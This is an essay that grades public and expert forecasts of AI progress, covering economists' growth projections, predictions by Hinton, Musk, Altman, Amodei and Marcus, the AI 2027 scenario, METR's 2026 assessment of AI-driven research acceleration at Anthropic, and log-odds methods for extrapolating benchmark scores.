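When economists gave written reasons for their growth forecasts, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, because firms had to reorganise their work around them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, adds that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that trade wars, lower immigration and an ageing population could offset some of the gains. A few economists pointed out that very capable AI might reduce measured output if it caused social unrest or if many people stopped working.

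Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-run forecasts differed more because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because they disagreed about how likely such AI was. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued the opposite, that disagreement about AI's economic effects comes mostly from different views about how much AI will improve. If Karger and colleagues are right, news of better models won't bring economists into agreement, because they will still differ about how quickly firms can put the models to use.

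The economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario also came with wide uncertainty. Combining their individual forecasts gives an 80% range of 1.2% to 6.4% for annual growth, and 1.2% would be weak for a five-year period even without AI.

### The record so far

Todd says that forecasters who expected no large early effect on growth or employment had been right as of October 2026. He had made the same prediction.

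This only weakly supports the forecasts for 2030. Growth in the rapid scenario differs from ordinary growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, which is less than the usual variation between years, so one or two years of data can't distinguish them. The rapid scenario also describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, so one would expect ordinary growth in 2026 whether or not rapid progress comes later.

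National averages can also hide losses among small groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but concluded that there was no widespread displacement. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were the main cause, the decline should be larger at firms that use it, so something else, such as weaker demand in those industries, may be partly responsible.

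The economists' forecast of 9.5% unemployment at ages 20 to 24 is unlikely to settle the question. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is employed, and one who returns to university may not be in the labour force. Researchers would need to track employment in the exposed occupations, as Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do.

### Public concern

AI Digest's participants also forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, up from about 0.4% in 2024, and the result was about 0.6%. Some participants expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would suddenly attract attention.

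Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. That would be a sensible way to forecast a small figure, but it would make the error weaker evidence of how they viewed politics. The result fell within 73% of the participants' 80% ranges, so they recognised some of their uncertainty.

The question measures priorities more than worry. A person can be anxious about AI and still consider inflation or the government a bigger problem. Someone who fears losing her job to AI might answer "unemployment", which wouldn't count. The forecast was too high, but the result doesn't show that Americans were unconcerned about AI.

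### Too low, too high or too early to judge

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low in both 2025 and 2026, and an outdated starting figure can explain only part of the error. Forecasts of public concern were too high, and experts overestimated how much time early-2025 tools would save experienced programmers. LEAP's forecast of work hours for 2025 underestimated the level but overestimated the growth rate.

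The forecasts of growth, unemployment and labour force participation in 2030 can't be tested yet, and neither can most of LEAP's other forecasts about deployment. The median expert on that panel expects that in 2030 AI will consume 7% of US electricity, self-driving cars will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, and 15% of adults will use AI for companionship or emotional support every day. The prediction that AI would be put to practical use without causing upheaval has held so far, but the people who made it greatly underestimated how much customers would spend on AI.

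## Predictions by company leaders, sceptics and scenario writers

Most people hear AI forecasts from company leaders or well-known critics rather than from surveys. These predictions are hard to score because they usually come from interviews or social media posts, with no stated probability and no agreed test of whether they came true.

Two projects that collect and grade such claims are the website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and a yearly review by jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong. Between them they list these five predictions:

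| Who and when | Claim | Due by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better "within five years" | 2021 | The number of US radiologists grew |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | No, by most standards |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Agents went on sale, with no clear effect on output |
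| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Probably not, even at Anthropic |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, July 2025 | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year | July 2026 | Arguably yes |

Hinton based his career advice on a forecast of what AI would be able to do, and the advice was clearly wrong. The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and AI Forecast Ledger cites a projection that it will grow by another 26% by 2055 without ending the shortage. Training takes about ten years after college, so a student who chose radiology in 2016 would be qualifying about now, when hospitals are eager to hire.

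Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than radiologists, and the number of radiologists employed can't show whether he was right. Hospitals might need more radiologists even if software read every scan better, because somebody still has to perform procedures, advise surgeons and take responsibility for the diagnosis. The usual quotation also leaves out his next remark, that it might take ten years, which have now also passed. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

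jessicata calls Musk's prediction mostly false but adds that it is hard to judge because AI's abilities are "jagged", far above ours at some tasks and far below at others. By the end of 2025, for example, AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but robots still folded shirts more slowly than a shop assistant. In 2025 Musk moved the date, saying that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and otherwise would arrive "next year for sure". Few of the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought superintelligence had arrived.

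Altman wrote "may", so strictly speaking he could not be wrong, but AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as missed. This seems fair for the second half of the claim, since the best experiment from early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The first half is more defensible, because several companies sold agents in 2025 that could write code or operate a web browser. Whether such products have "joined the workforce" depends on how one interprets the phrase.

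Whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on which code one counts. A short script can generate millions of lines that nobody needs, so jessicata looks only at code that large technology companies added to their products. By that measure, the AI-written share was probably below 90% in September 2025. One reader pointed to an evaluation that found the prediction false even at Anthropic. Another replied that Anthropic might not be the most favourable case, because programmers at ordinary companies write more of the repetitive code that AI handles well.

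Even if AI had written 90% of code, it would have saved programmers less time than that figure suggests. If a programmer spends 30% of her week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that work, she saves at most 27% of her week, and less once she has checked the results.

### Schmidt, Marcus and mathematics

Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. He also reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Schmidt's forecast was "pure fantasy".

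Schmidt didn't say what would make an AI system a world-class mathematician. By his deadline, OpenAI's model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and Anthropic's had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A young mathematician with those two results could expect job offers from the best universities. But she would also be able to choose her own problems and build new theories, which Yu Deng and others consider the most important part of the profession. Schmidt's prediction was right if the results are enough, but early or wrong if the system must also be able to do that work.

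The largest claims came after the deadline. In *AI #196*, Zvi credits the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. He writes that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, a length that specialists might conceivably read.

A small difference in timing can change whether a prediction is graded true or false. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. jessicata marked this prediction false. OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem nine months after the deadline, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed it. McLau was overconfident about 2025, but he may still have been closer than the typical AI researcher, who expected such a solution in the 2050s.

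In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official AGI date from an AI company and gives reasons to doubt it. Anthropic said such systems would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person working at a computer, and reason on their own for hours, days or even weeks. A reader of jessicata's review noted that this is a weaker claim than it seems, because a discovery worth a Nobel Prize usually takes years. By October 2026 AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, but mostly by assisting people, so it is doubtful that Anthropic had the system it described by then.

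### The sceptics' record

Sceptics mostly predict that something will not happen soon, and such predictions are more likely to come true over short periods. In his annual list of predictions, Marcus forecast that 2025 would not bring AGI, that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. These predictions held, but most forecasts that expected an ordinary year would have held too.

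Marcus also made a more specific prediction, that no single AI system would manage more than four of ten tasks by the end of 2025. The tasks came from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without errors, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. jessicata marked him correct, judging that AI could perhaps do a reading task on the list but not four of the ten. A reader thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the programming task as well, which would bring the total to two, still within Marcus's limit of four.

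The bet runs until the end of 2027, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks. One task is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. After the Lean proofs of 2026, Marcus would find it hard to deny that AI can do this.

Marcus has predicted well on reliability and jobs but badly on mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and AI improved fastest. He also predicted that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". Sceptics have usually been right about this sort of claim, though the year isn't over.

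Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more testable claim about language models in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it's obvious to people that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He argued that no model trained on text would ever learn this, not even a "GPT-5000", because nobody writes such things down. The following year, GPT-4 could easily answer such questions. LeCun could reply that giving the right answer isn't the same as understanding how objects move, but then his example couldn't be used to test his claim.

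His broader claim is that language models will not lead to human-level AI, however large they get. In March 2025 he ruled out reaching it that way within two years, so that forecast can be checked in March 2027. He also forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away, which AI Forecast Ledger lists as pending. Judging the broader claim will raise the same problem as the AAAI survey's question about "current AI approaches", because the leading systems of 2026 also learn by trial and error and use software tools.

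### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, the roboticist who gave 2200 as his date for AGI, has been unusually willing to let people check his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list covering self-driving cars, AI, robots and space travel, and he has graded it every New Year's Day since. He intends to continue until 2050. Most entries give a year before which something will not happen. For several kinds of machine he dated the first laboratory demonstration and the finished product separately:

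| System | Laboratory demonstration | In use or on sale |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent that remembers context for a long time and doesn't become repetitive | 2023 or later | 2025 |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 or later | 2028 or later |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 or later | 2030 or later if expensive, 2035 or later if affordable |

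This format avoids the confusion over Hinton's remark, because a video of a robot climbing somebody's stairs would count only towards the first date, the one for a demonstration. It also records how long the forecaster expects deployment to take after that, which most forecasters leave unstated. Brooks expected an affordable home robot about nine years after a demonstration.

The conversational agent was the first of these to arrive. ChatGPT appeared a month before 2023, Brooks's date for a demonstration, so he was about right, though the first version had little memory. He allowed two more years for deployment, but ChatGPT had millions of users within days. Software can be deployed faster than robots because a company can copy it to every customer at once instead of having to build, deliver and repair each unit.

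Brooks's clearest miss was his prediction that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks doesn't consider the cars truly driverless because remote staff still help them when they get stuck, though passengers would probably call a car with nobody at the wheel driverless.

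Brooks's forecasts of the form "not before 2030" fail only if the event comes early, an advantage sceptics usually have. He still deserves some credit, because many of his dates were close enough that the forecasts could have failed, and in 2018 several carmakers were promising driverless cars by about 2020.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, summarises the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

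People took the story seriously partly because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post in which Kokotajlo had described the next five years. He wrote it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander thinks he got nearly everything right up to 2025. The exceptions include a wave of AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. Kokotajlo also expected US limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Alexander is a colleague and may have judged the post generously, but those two predictions were too late, and enthusiasts usually predict events too early.

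A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained ten independent events, each 80% likely, the chance of all ten happening would be only 11%. The AI Futures Project therefore grades the scenario by comparing its pace with actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, it estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

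These percentages make a large difference to the dates. In the story, AI passes the human level about 26 months after publication, around June 2027. At 65% of the speed, this would take 40 months and happen in August 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would happen between September 2027 and May 2028. (The calculation assumes a constant pace, although the story depends on progress speeding up.)

Todd explains that AI 2027 was written around the date its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. Their rough median for a superhuman programmer was 2028 when the scenario came out. If the main events happened in 2029, the scenario would be wrong, but the forecasts behind it might still look reasonable.

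In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes that AI is progressing at close to the pace in *AI 2027*. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI, he finds that the systems reliably complete much shorter tasks than the scenario implies. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the scenario, so the gap was widening. Naam blames the mistaken impression on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He used little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail, but the next important evidence came from that company.

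### How the authors forecast in August

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was mainly forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder". Its test is whether the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates, assuming that companies go as fast as they can:

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
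|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts were not very stable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was about two years earlier than at the start of the year.

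Their favourite simple method starts with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

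The forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is poorly known. METR's experiment on experienced programmers suggested an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but the experiment missed some of AI's benefits and METR thought the estimate too low. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

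### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing Anthropic employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

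Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, modelled on one from Epoch AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the underlying rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test problems were, the results ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

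METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two just to program and get running, and that with AI he was willing to try more of them. Others handed ten ideas at a time to AI agents.

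Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, saying in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. For example, researchers who come up with ten times as many ideas still have to share the same chips.

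The estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement at vaguer work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But some of the growth rates had recently risen further, and AI might soon take over more of the research. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion.

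Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepts many of METR's conclusions, but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models.

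### The update of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, the *AI 2027* team brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Lifland's median for this had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

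They started from an estimate that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which makes 1.7 in total. In their reconstruction of *AI 2027*, progress reaches this speed around April 2027, so by this measure reality was five months ahead of the story. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 in place of 1.9, the same calculation gives 1.24, and with its upper figure of 3 it gives 2.6.

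The group then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

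Most of these dates fall in 2027, but they are not independent, because all of them come from extending recent trends and several use Anthropic's data. The authors also wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Their own August forecasts had been badly off. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The old model may have been wrong, or the new estimate may be too high. A forecaster who gets an uncertain measurement of a result they had considered very unlikely should usually move some way towards the measurement but remain somewhat suspicious of it. The authors examined several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

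Other forecasters were less convinced that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. Zvi puts the chance at under 50%, "but not so far under", in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The METR report surprised well-informed people, including METR's own team, but Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it shouldn't have, since AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

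The condition about a deliberate slowdown may make the forecast impossible to score. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and the update advocates a pause across the whole industry. If companies do slow down and no superhuman researcher appears by the end of 2027, nobody will know whether the forecast was right.

### Three tallies

Reviewers who have tried to add up the public record have reached different totals, largely because they counted different predictions.

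| Tally | How it chose its cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| jessicata, predictions about 2025 | A convenience sample, with a preference for specific, near-term claims | Mostly too optimistic about AI's capabilities |
| AI Forecast Ledger, September 2026 | The "loudest" public predictions | One of five settled claims came true |
| Todd, October 2026 | His own numerical forecasts and those of experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders over 18 months | Leaders slightly too early, nearly everyone else too slow |

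jessicata graded 11 predictions, and eight of them expected too much. One person predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and the best was about 37%. The only clear underestimate was jessicata's own, that a certain kind of word puzzle would still defeat AI. The review acknowledges that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results.

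AI Forecast Ledger's four misses are the predictions by Hinton, Musk, Altman and Amodei. Its one success is the prediction of a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the site credits to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. But in a 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky put the chance at only 16% or a little more. That was a better forecast than Christiano's 8%, but both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Six more predictions were still open, three of them listed as on track, so the site's 20% success rate could change a great deal within a few years.

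Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. By that rule, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code should come true between September 2025 and September 2026. At the upper end of the range, events take three times as long as predicted, which would add a year to a six-month forecast but ten years to a five-year one.

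## Why the forecasts missed and why the tallies disagree

Todd gives two main reasons why his forecasts from early 2025 were too low. He misjudged how benchmark scores rise, and he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Other forecasters' mistakes help show how much each reason explains.

### How benchmark scores rise

If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, it is tempting to expect 6% a year later. But if AI keeps improving at the same pace, the score is more likely to be about 8%. Log-odds show why. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

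ln(p/(1 − p))

In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71) is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81). A rise from 10% to 12% is much smaller (0.2).

This scale suits benchmarks because their problems vary in difficulty. A weak system solves only the few easiest ones. As it improves, it reaches the large group of middling problems and its score climbs quickly, then slows again when only the hardest remain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this S-shaped curve with the formula

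score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise, and σ turns log-odds back into a score. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If capability rises by the same amount every year, so do the log-odds. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks and found that the capability of the leading models had risen at a roughly constant rate, although the formula contains no dates.

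In an invented example, two forecasters see the same rise from 2% to 4% and extend it in different ways:

| Year | Adding 2 points a year | Adding 0.71 to the log-odds each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |

The second method is better but depends heavily on the starting score. On a benchmark of 300 problems, a system scores 1% if it solves three and 2% if it solves six. Those three extra problems raise the log-odds by 0.7, which is a full year of progress in this example. Forecasts for new, very hard benchmarks are therefore especially unreliable.

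LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro seems to add about the same number of points each year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, a rise of about five points a year. The best models had solved one problem in 15, or about 7%, when the survey opened, so reaching 14% meant a rise of about 0.8 in log-odds. Four more rises of that size would have taken the score to about 81% in 2030.

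The 2021 forecasters seem to have avoided this mistake and still missed badly. They expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022 and to 52% by June 2025. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.67 in the first ten months and an average of 0.67 a year afterwards, almost exactly a straight line. But Minerva scored 50.3%, a rise of 2.6, which they had expected to take nearly four years.

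The same calculation for AI Digest's 2025 survey, using the starting scores after o3, shows errors in both directions:

| Benchmark | Expected step in log-odds | Actual step |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 to 2022 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

A forecaster can know the shape of the curve without knowing how fast AI will move along it or where it ends. Faulty questions can keep the highest possible score below 100%. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested on SWE-bench Verified had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast of 88% therefore required a single system to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

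Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, built the S-curve into their method. They extended the trend in ratings from a website where users compare two models' answers, and converted the ratings into benchmark scores. For January 2026 they forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified, 66% on Cybench and 0.73 on RE-Bench. The results at the end of 2025 were 80.9%, 82% and 1.13. AI Digest's participants made similar errors on the first two but were much closer on RE-Bench, with a forecast of 1.1. Pimpale and colleagues expected their RE-Bench forecast to be conservative, because their data came only from tests in which nobody had tried hard to get the best out of the models. They had also fitted their curves mostly to models that predated "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they warned that reasoning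 models might progress faster.

### Whether the faster trend would last

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using the approach of Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. A speedup of that size would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months and raise growth over two years from 11-fold to 28-fold.

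A forecaster in early 2025 had little evidence that this would continue. By the end of 2024, only two of the record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's list had come out, o1-mini and o1, three months apart. They could reasonably suspect a one-off jump. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The faster trend lasted. Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Starting from o1's score of 142.7 in December 2024, the old rate would have produced about 154 by June 2026, the new rate about 165, and a halfway forecast about 160. The actual record that month was 162.5. (Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so later editions may give somewhat different figures.)

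Someone who split the difference was therefore about ten weeks behind after 18 months, and someone who stuck to the old trend was about seven months behind. Such delays can explain a low forecast for the end of 2026, but not why AI researchers expected a machine to solve a famous open problem only in the 2050s.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more formally. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the later data. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. The fourth measure, from a benchmark called WeirdML V2 that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from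 before reasoning models, so the analysts could easily have missed one. The results are good evidence that progress sped up in programming and mathematics, but they came out in April 2026, too late for anyone choosing a trend in early 2025.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), published two months earlier, predicts instead that progress will stall unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. It fits METR's time horizons with S-curves, which level off. The S-curve fitted the past data better than the two alternatives in the same model. But the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by another six points between February and June 2026, with no sign of a plateau. The S-curve could still be right if the plateau is yet to come or a new breakthrough has postponed it. Extending a trend can't settle this because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and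 Scenario Analysis* points out, the method assumes continuity and can't predict either a breakthrough or a plateau.

Forecasters can also give too much weight to the latest jump. After o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, an analyst at Epoch AI expected the score to clearly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. The result was 40.7%. The analyst now sees two mistakes in the forecast, reading too much into o3 and assuming that models would solve nearly all the graduate-level problems before the research-level ones.

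### What the forecasters knew and wanted

Knowing about AI probably helps people forecast it. In the 2022 tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on the surprising AI results. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall, and simple rules did at least as well as the typical participant.

A small study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute gives a better idea of where the two groups disagree. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, so the superforecasters had mainly doubted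 that AI would reach that level in time.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the consequences. The experts gave a median probability of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, and assuming a threefold acceleration didn't close the gap. These numbers are only suggestive because there were 18 participants.

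Long-run optimism seems to have affected accuracy less than one might expect. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 usually forecast higher benchmark scores. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, which should have favoured them, but they did no better than people who expected HLMI later, presumably because they overshot often enough to lose their advantage.

Low effort explains some individual answers. The survey listed the highest scores thought possible on each RE-Bench problem, which average 1.82, but some participants forecast more than that. Todd describes his own LEAP forecasts as rushed. But low effort is unlikely to be the main problem, because participants in the 2022 tournament had four months to discuss their answers and still thought an olympiad gold medal by 2025 very unlikely.

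There is little evidence on how incentives affected the forecasts. Company leaders want investors and customers, which might be why the dates they predicted were a little early, but their companies' revenue projections were too low. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, though nobody appears to have measured how this affects their forecasts. Guessing at companies' incentives also misled some of AI Digest's participants about Cybench.

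### Which questions people ask

Pimpale and colleagues wanted benchmarks that were difficult, economically valuable, popular and easy to mark. Most people who organise forecasts probably want the same. AI companies also look for such tasks, because a system can learn by trial and error if a computer marks its answers, and a record on a popular benchmark is good publicity. Questions chosen this way are therefore likely to be about things that will soon improve quickly. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own finding, since the three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming.

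A high score on such a test may also mean less than it seems to. In METR's study, both groups thought scores above human level on RE-Bench would be little evidence of whether progress was about to speed up. Many participants already expected such scores by 2027, and one thought companies would end up training for the test, perhaps without meaning to.

The evidence in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does not fully support its statement that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade", a strong version of the popular claim that experts always underestimate AI. The paper relies on Steinhardt's contests and on o3's jump on FrontierMath. But Steinhardt's forecasters expected too much progress on altered images, and in the second year the Metaculus forecast was close to the results. The paper also repeats the view that experts did even worse than professional forecasters,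 which Steinhardt dropped after seeing experts' formal predictions. The sudden jump by o3 shows that experts were wrong only if they had predicted something else.

The wider record is mixed too. By early 2023, AI had achieved about as many tasks as researchers had predicted in 2016, though language tasks came earlier than expected and robotics tasks later. Experts overestimated how much time early-2025 AI tools would save programmers.

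The claim that experts underestimated AI is therefore best limited to mathematics, code and text, and mostly to problems with answers that are easy to check. The error is still serious, and the choice of questions can't explain all of it. AI Impacts is unlikely to have picked the unsolved mathematics problem because success looked close, since the median respondent put it decades away. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which isn't a test that companies can train a model to pass.

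### One event in two tallies

Panels of experts mostly look too cautious, while lists of famous quotations mostly look too bold. Both findings can be correct, because the same event can be evidence of excessive caution in one tally and of hype in another. If OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, McLau's prediction of 2025 was nine months too early and the median researcher's date was 28 years too late. The first counts as false in jessicata's tally, and the second counts as a large underestimate of progress in Todd's.

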